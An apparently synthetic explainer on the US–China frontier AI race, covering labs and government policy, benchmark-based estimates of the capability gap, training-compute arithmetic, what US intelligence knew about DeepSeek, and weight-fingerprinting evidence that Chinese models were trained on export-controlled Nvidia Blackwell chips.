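# The US–China AI race and what each government knows about the other's frontier projects

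## Who is racing, and what would it mean to know a rival's AI program?

The US–China AI race is the competition between American and Chinese companies, with growing involvement from both governments, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American labs lead, by six to nine months according to *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency. Officials in Washington and Beijing treat the race as a matter of national security, and each government has begun to restrict what the other side can buy, use or copy. Each bases these decisions on its understanding of the other side's projects, which outsiders can see only in part.

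Much of the alarm concerns what the labs hope to build next. A researcher from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told a congressional subcommittee that the leading companies are working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. They then plan to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The term "superintelligence" has since acquired a looser official use. In September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That is why VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes two Chinese companies as superintelligence developers, although the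 article is about delays to their next commercial models. Readers of recent American documents have to work out from context which sense is meant.

### The labs and their governments

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Elon Musk's xAI all began as AI developers. Google and Meta were already large technology companies and spent their own money on models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competing at the very front.

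The federal government relies largely on voluntary cooperation from these companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the National Security Agency (the US signals-intelligence service) and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. It also sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the order, nothing in this arrangement authorizes mandatory licensing. On September 29, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord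 on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force.

The US government can still treat American AI labs harshly. In March 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it bar its contractors from using the company's products. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's account, attributes the decision to Anthropic's insistence on certain contractual limits on government use of its models, and to its public statements about them. The government argued in court that Anthropic could manipulate the software. A California court struck down one designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in late September by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling. Whichever side is right, the dispute suggests that the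 government does not run Anthropic, because it would have little need to blacklist a lab it ran itself.

The best-known Chinese labs are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai, also called Zhipu. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and startled American investors with a cheap, capable model in early 2025. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, the internet group, makes Qwen. Gul lists many other companies with their own model families, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Meituan, a food-delivery firm, joined only in June 2026, with a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul thinks Chinese releases so often surprise even seasoned China watchers partly because the work is spread across so many companies. An intelligence service that followed only the four best-known labs could easily have missed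 Meituan.

Chinese AI labs are also businesses with customers and rivals, though Beijing supervises what they may send abroad. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times in July, said that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss possible limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The report relies on unnamed sources, and neither the officials nor the companies responded to Reuters. In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that, days later, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

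A government may not fully know what even its own country's AI companies are building. The CSET witness urged Washington to understand and monitor the technology inside leading American companies, which suggests that it was not already doing so. Chinese officials who discuss limits on unreleased models presumably know something about them, but the Reuters report does not establish how much.

### How a frontier model is made, and what shows from outside

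A frontier lab needs chips, data, algorithms and people. The chips, housed in data centers, supply compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Engineers measure compute in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or by the number of chips. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, which takes a great deal of compute, the model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data, much of it internet text. In post-training, the developers refine how it performs particular tasks. Training produces a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights.

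Most American frontier labs keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. Most leading Chinese labs publish the weights of at least some models, so anyone with powerful enough computers can run and test them. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House cyber official, compared a closed model to eating at a restaurant and an open one to getting the recipe. The comparison is a little generous to open models because, as Edelman cautioned, many come without the data or the training process. Someone can run such a model without knowing how the lab made it or what the lab will make next.

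Chips and the electricity that powers them are the easiest parts of an AI program to observe. Edelman observed that people in the industry now measure a data center by the power it draws, from 50 megawatts up to a gigawatt, and a site of that size is physically large. Even so, published figures for compute differ widely. Wang gives the United States roughly seven times China's compute, while 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives it roughly sixteen times. Compute is hard to count partly because Chinese labs can use chips outside China. Moonshot rents computing power and prefers overseas providers, according to a person with knowledge of its operations whom Reuters quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A count of chips in China would therefore miss much of what Moonshot trains on.

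People are fairly visible too, since researchers publish, change jobs and have colleagues who talk. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Data is harder to observe, and the data that matters is changing as post-training takes a larger share of compute. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. A data center probably looks much the same from outside whichever stage of training it is running.

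One way of getting data, distillation, leaves records on the rival's own servers. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot had already denied that its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation, and had credited changes to the model's architecture instead.

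That dispute is hard for an outsider to settle because a lab's algorithms, the methods it uses to turn chips and data into capable models, are the hardest part of its program to observe. In November 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If the company is right, nobody could have predicted the model's performance by counting the company's chips.

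### Five things a government might know

"Knowing about the other side's AI" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the rest.

- Resources: how many chips, how much power, money and talent a project can draw on.
- Present capability: what its best model can do today, including models it has not released.
- Rate of progress: how fast that capability is rising, and whether the pace will hold.
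- Aims: what the lab and its government are trying to build, whether superintelligence or cheap, useful software for factories and hospitals.
- Use: what the state will do with the model once it exists, for instance in espionage or war.

In the autumn, outsiders could begin to measure what Z.ai's GLM-5.4 could do from the day it came out. The public knew about its larger successor, GLM-5.5, only from unnamed people who told Reuters that it would have roughly three trillion parameters, that it was behind schedule, and that new American limits on overseas computing could delay it until 2027. An analyst with perfect test results for GLM-5.4 would still have had to guess what GLM-5.5 could do. Testing either model would not show whether the Chinese military meant to adopt it, or for what purpose.

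Past releases are a better guide to the rate of progress, but only while conditions stay the same. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that six-month pace, its next major model would come out in early 2027. A person familiar with the company expects it around the middle of that year instead, because the new American rule threatens the computing power Moonshot rents.

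Analysts also confuse one kind of knowledge with another without noticing. Qian complains that people in the American debate mistake China's resources for useful capability and its stated ambitions for achievements. For example, commentators say China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry accounts for almost two-thirds of China's consumption, and spare power does not supply the advanced chips that Chinese labs lack. The stated ambitions come mostly from central policy documents, which show what officials want but are weak evidence of what any lab has achieved.

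Beijing faces the same difficulty with American labs, and closed models make it worse because Chinese analysts cannot download the weights of a model like Claude. They can read what Anthropic publishes and use its products where they can get access, but they must infer what remains unreleased and what the US government intends to do with it.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The response alarms the first state, which takes further steps, and both may end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Doubt about the other side's intentions is enough to cause this, because a cautious government will prepare for the more threatening possibility.

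The reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model for cybersecurity professionals, follows this pattern closely. Finding flaws in software helps an owner repair its own systems and break into someone else's. The Trump administration worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere might misuse American AI. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from Mythos and a sister model, Fable, and the company switched both off worldwide because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government later lifted the controls on Fable, but in July only selected American organizations had Mythos. Two sources cited in The Straits Times said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might turn Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that China needed to develop its own. Kyle Chan,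 a China technology specialist at Brookings, voiced the opposite fear, that China would have such a model first and could test it on American defenses.

Edelman is more hopeful about this particular technology. He thinks defenders may gain a major advantage, because AI can repair code that companies would otherwise ship with many vulnerabilities. If so, the dilemma is milder than it looks. But Beijing would still have to trust that Washington was using Mythos for repairs, because the model's abilities alone would not show how it was being used.

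American chip controls may have set off a similar spiral. Chan told Brookings that they slow Chinese training in the near term but have also pushed Beijing to build a complete domestic semiconductor industry. Edelman asked whether Washington had created a self-fulfilling prophecy, but said "we may never know", since Chinese leaders had long talked of making their own chips.

Frontier AI development resembles a weapons program less than talk of an arms race implies. States commission missiles, pay for them and decide who may have them, whereas companies build frontier models, mostly with private money and for paying customers. Edelman guesses that the free cash flow of a few American technology giants exceeds what the Chinese Communist Party can raise for frontier AI, though he invited others to check the calculation. The models are also dual-use, meaning the same system can serve a hospital,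 a bank or a military. For that reason, according to the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that the competition as a whole is not an arms race, though they accept that it could include one in military applications.

The programs are also partly public. American developers download Chinese models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and Chan says many Chinese developers love using Claude. Each side can test some of the other's models, which it could never do with a rival's warheads, so present capability is much easier to judge than it was for most secret weapons. Testing a model helps less in working out how the state will use it. When the model is a general-purpose product from a private company, the state may not have decided yet, and then there is no plan for a spy to steal.

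### Is it a race?

Many American officials have no doubt that the United States and China are in an AI race. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a contest between the two countries that will shape the global balance of power for decades. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

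Some critics of the race metaphor argue that the two countries have different goals. Chan holds that American labs are pursuing AGI, while China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. That claim about China needs its own evidence, but if it is even roughly right, the image of a single finish line is wrong. Others say the race to AGI is predominantly between American companies, a view quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Some also suspect that the word "race" is politically convenient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they have a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation.

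The critics disagree about China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Edelman takes nearly the opposite view, that racing is a political and economic imperative in China and more of an after-the-fact justification in the United States. They may be talking about different things, since a country can race hard for technological self-reliance without racing for superintelligence.

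Repeating the claim that the two countries are racing can also make it true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the American account takes hold. Chinese planners who hear a US cabinet secretary speak of an arms race cannot safely assume that he is using the phrase only to argue for more power plants.

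## How far behind are Chinese models, and how well can outsiders measure it?

Most 2026 estimates of the gap in time put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates vary more because of differences in the models compared, the tasks used, and the method of converting score gaps into time than because of conflicting test results.

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI downloads open-weight models and runs them on its own cloud servers against benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, and a longer report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), followed in July. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and keeps a running collection of its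 findings, *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking skills.

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of the score. These include Stanford University's AI Index, Bloomberg Intelligence's figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-owned newspaper China Daily's estimate in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

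| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, ECI | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | Evidence to Congress | Chinese and US models | about 7 months |
| 2026 | Stanford AI Index | Chinese and US models | 2.7% |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months, or 8 points |
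| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Chinese and US models | 6% |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and the US frontier | about 6 months; on cyber, 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Chinese and US models | about 3% |

The GLM-5.2 figures are measured from the release dates of the American models that CAISI judged most similar, which were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber.

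Several rows cover open-weight models rather than Chinese models specifically. This made little difference in the first half of 2026, because the strongest open-weight models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, were Chinese. It may matter more from now on, because measures of open-weight models would leave out Alibaba's large Qwen 4 model, which is available only over the internet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

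### Points, percentages and months

A score gap is the distance between two models on the same day. A time lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. To convert one into the other, divide by the leader's speed:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points the frontier gains per year

If the frontier index rises 15 points a year, roughly the recent pace of the ECI, a 5-point gap equals 4 months (12 × 5 ÷ 15). If the frontier sped up to 30 points a year, the same gap would equal only 2 months, although the follower would be no closer in ability.

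Epoch's own figures for May seem to break this rule. Its average gap of 8 points should equal 6.4 months, but it reported a lag of four. The difference comes from Epoch's test for whether a model has caught up, which favors the open model. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months, close to the 6.4 months expected from the rule.

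The frontier also moves in jumps, which averages hide. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), by the GitHub user yaroslavvb, uses a different measure, the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In mid-June GLM-5.2 had 51 points on it, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60. Describing GLM-5.2 as 3.4 months behind gives a very different impression from describing it as 9 points behind. The 3.4-month figure is also backward-looking, so it doesn't indicate how long a Chinese lab will need to match Fable 5.

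Percentages are the least useful way to express the gap, because they depend on where a scale starts. In the spring, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a gap of 5%. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 37%. Adding 1,000 to every score on CAISI's scale would reduce that gap to 20% without any change in the models. Stanford's figure of 2.7% may be accurate, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about how far behind in time Chinese models are.

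The gap between two models' scores on CAISI's scale shows how much their odds of solving the same task differ. CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from the design of school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, and jointly estimates each model's ability θ and each task's difficulty δ. A model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points therefore multiplies them by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

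### Which way the errors push

Developers choose which results to publish, which usually makes the gap look smaller. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's tests put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% against 96% for GPT-5.5. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles whose test questions are not public, V4 scored 46% against 79%. On PortBench, a private coding test that CAISI wrote, it scored 44% against 78%.

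CAISI may not be neutral, since it describes its work as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, and outsiders cannot check PortBench. But CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, and the gap is about as wide on the ARC puzzles, which an independent foundation wrote.

A model can do better on public tests than on private ones without cheating. The newsletter Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Chinese labs have an extra reason to do so, because their scores affect their share prices and their ability to raise money. *How far behind are open models*, by the operators of the private benchmark WeirdML, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's estimate of four months would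 bring it close to CAISI's estimate of eight. Some of the agreement is probably luck, since Epoch and CAISI tested different models and used different rules for deciding when one model had caught up with another.

Distillation could have the same effect. A distilled model might do well on familiar kinds of tasks and badly elsewhere, so public benchmarks would overstate its ability. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible, but the scores would be much the same if the lab had simply not trained the model to attack software.

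Test conditions more often exaggerate the gap. Owners of private benchmarks may run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of these companies run the models badly. CAISI avoids this by hosting the models itself, and checks its setup by reproducing a score that the developer has published. Prompt wording also affects scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

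Comparisons that let each model process the same amount of text also leave out price. In UK AISI's long hacking exercises, every model could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At list prices, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for each one with Claude, a case UK AISI's comparison does not cover.

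Unreleased models can make the estimated gap too small or too large. Epoch warns that closed labs sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which makes the measured gap too small. But Chinese labs also hold models back. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The error depends on how much longer one country's labs wait to release a finished model than the other's. Neither country's delay is public, but if American labs typically waited four months and Chinese labs one, the true lag would be three months longer than the release dates suggest.

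### Kimi K3: third in July, ninth in September

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published its results on 35 benchmarks. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

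K3 itself had not become worse, but a follower's lag grows by a day every day until its next release, and its rank can fall even faster when several rivals are within a few points of each other. In August, K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. CAISI and UK AISI count the lag from one release date to another, which measures it when it is shortest, while Epoch's day-by-day average includes the wait for the next model.

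Artificial Analysis then changed the benchmarks in its index. In late November Tom's Hardware listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, a gap of 18 points compared with 3 in August. The gap widened partly because American labs had released stronger models and partly because of the new benchmarks, including one on how often a model makes things up, on which Chinese models did worse. Separating the two effects would require scores for the same models on both versions of the index. Tom's Hardware also warned that the lag could reach nine months, but this is a projection based on tighter limits on chips and distillation. The article treats Epoch's October finding as a measure of general intelligence, although it concerned only hacking skills.

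K3 was much weaker at hacking than its rank suggested. A week after the release, the two governments' institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated break-in to a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

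The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, which was sensible because K3's overall cyber estimate rested on ExploitBench alone. Small differences on that benchmark also call for caution. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on it, and the joint assessment two weeks later scored it at 24%.

### Chips and training compute

Outsiders can also estimate how much computation went into training a model, and this is fairly easy for open-weight models. A standard approximation is that training takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token of training data. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch lists the same figure and labels it "Confident".

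American closed labs publish less, so outsiders know more about the compute used to train Chinese models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶, but marks both figures as speculative. If they are roughly right, GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 about 86 times as much. Yet Kimi K2.5, which came out half a year after Grok 4, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against Grok 4's 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Better methods, distillation and training aimed at benchmarks could each explain part of how Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with less compute.

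The argument over DeepSeek's training cost comes partly from confusing the cost of one training run with the cost of a research program. DeepSeek said the final run of V3 took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many headlines left that out. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation. Both figures can be true, because DeepSeek said the run used 2,048 chips, which is about 4% of such a stock, and on that many chips it would have taken about 57 days.

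The stated training run is also physically plausible. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by 2.8 million chip-hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a normal efficiency for training. Outsiders can't check the figure of 50,000 chips this way. A model's weights and training data indicate how much computing its final run needed, but not how many chips its developer owns or whether they include the newer Blackwell chips that a US official later claimed DeepSeek had used.

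National totals are even less reliable, as the gap between the sevenfold and sixteenfold estimates of the American advantage in compute suggests. Counting chips is not enough, because their speeds differ so much. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) in low-precision arithmetic and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 when it runs models, so an estimate that treated the two chips as equal would be off by a factor of 25.

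### What tests of released models can establish

Public tests are best at establishing the minimum a model can do. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the simulated break-in by itself. The network had no active defenders and included a deliberate path for the attacker, so UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone gives it a way in. Later tests might show that K3 can do more, but they are unlikely to overturn that finding.

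Failing a test is weaker evidence of a model's ability than passing one. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the same exercise, UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. It might have got further with better instructions or better software around it.

Rankings are fairly reliable when evaluators using different tests agree. CAISI and UK AISI each found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and an American model has consistently topped the general indexes. In November 2025, CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model it knew of, trailed the leading American models.

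It is much less clear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, but Epoch's figure for open models rose from three months in its October 2025 study to four in May. The autumn rankings suggest that the American lead has grown since the summer, though nobody has repeated CAISI's broad tests on the newest models from both countries. More precise figures might not settle the argument in Washington. When Qian asked people there how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

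Outsiders can only guess at the abilities of models they cannot test, such as Z.ai's unreleased GLM-5.5. UK AISI cautioned that its July results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability seen in GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

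## How much does the US government know about Chinese frontier projects?

The public record suggests that the US government knows much less about Chinese models before their release than after it. Until a model is released, officials depend on spies, intercepted messages, tips from companies and whatever the lab has told its customers or investors. They seldom publish what they find.

American claims about Chinese AI vary widely in how well they are supported. Some rest on published evidence that outsiders can check, such as a model's weights or a court case. Some are official assertions without published evidence, which may be true and well founded, though nobody outside government can tell. Others are inferences from known facts to something nobody has observed. Support for a claim can also grow over time. In February 2026, an unnamed official said, without giving evidence, that DeepSeek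 had trained a model on banned American chips, and nine months later an outside researcher published evidence for part of that claim.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, later described the 18-member US intelligence community as "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. In the last week of January, he was still asking reporters whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). R1's weights were free to download by then, so any agency with a suitable server could have begun testing its abilities. Warner may have known more than he could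 tell reporters.

Some US officials had a kind of warning that OpenAI's competitors could soon catch up. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's work with national security agencies, told a conference in June 2025 that the company had talked to senior officials, including people from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before it released its first reasoning model in September 2024. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared about five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025).

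OpenAI had therefore correctly predicted when another lab would catch up, but Mulligan said it had not expected the first to do so to be Chinese. She called it a jarring moment for OpenAI, its rivals and the government. Her account deserves some caution because it is a recollection, and her job is to sell AI to the officials she was describing. It is easier to believe, though, because it is not especially flattering to OpenAI. It also suggests that senior officials' understanding of Chinese reasoning models was based at least partly on an American company's guesses.

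DeepSeek had hidden surprisingly little. In February 2024 it published a paper describing GRPO, the training method it would later use for R1. In November it put a public preview of a reasoning model online, about ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The V3 paper, in late December, gave the figures for the final training run and mentioned that DeepSeek had used a model from its "R1 series" to improve V3. R1 came out less than four weeks later.

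Those publications did not show how good the finished R1 would be, when it would be released, or how many chips DeepSeek had in total, so even an alert intelligence service could have been wrong on these points. Surprise that a Chinese lab was building reasoning models at all is harder to excuse, and inattention explains it better than concealment does. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies missed the signs or whether an analyst saw them and failed to interest anyone senior.

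In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation, and said its model "appears to be" powered by advanced American chips. Both claims are inferences, as the committee's wording indicates. According to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*, the committee also put the American lead at about three months, rather than the often-cited 18. That is shorter than any gap Epoch AI has measured since its series began in 2023, so the committee may have overcorrected after being surprised once.

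### Banned chips

The second case began in December 2025, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model with smuggled Blackwell chips. Blackwell chips were Nvidia's most advanced, and US rules barred their sale to China. Unnamed sources said that buyers had installed the chips in data centers in countries where the sale was legal, waited for inspectors from server companies to approve the sites, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized the story but added no evidence.

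Smuggling of this general kind certainly happens. Two days earlier, the Justice Department had announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a US-based network that smuggled Nvidia's AI chips to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) describes the case, which makes The Information's story more plausible but doesn't connect DeepSeek to any particular chip.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, and the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls". The Telegraph India ran a fuller version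 of the Reuters story, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The official's account may not be independent of The Information's article. The official spoke two months after the article and could have drawn on the same people or on the article itself. The official added the location in Inner Mongolia and the claim that DeepSeek planned to remove technical signs of its American chips. An agency might have learned of such a plan from an informant or an intercepted message, or the official might have guessed it.

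For months nobody outside government could test any of this. DeepSeek released V4 on April 23, about seven weeks later than Reuters had said was possible. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that it was three to six months behind the best American models. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were worried that Chinese firms had acquired Blackwells by a different route, using overseas subsidiaries to exploit a gap in the rules. These officials had evidently not concluded that smuggling explained everything.

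The first published technical evidence came in November 2026 from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DePue worked entirely from weights that the Chinese labs had published.

Before training, software fills a new model with random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but a graphics chip divides the work among its processor cores, and the number of cores affects where each number ends up in the model. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips have 148 cores, its GB200 and GB300 have 152, and its older Hopper chips leave a different pattern. Training changes most of the initial numbers but leaves a few almost untouched. DePue searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that reproduced those few.

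With that many attempts, some will look like matches by chance. As a rule of thumb, the best of N chance results lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, or 7.7 for 6 trillion attempts. DePue puts the figure at about 8. His strongest matches for six Chinese models, including both versions of DeepSeek V4, were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above the average. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

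DePue then tested real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, says that a B300 reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of numbers he had selected from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 445 of them exactly. A Hopper chip could not reproduce them.

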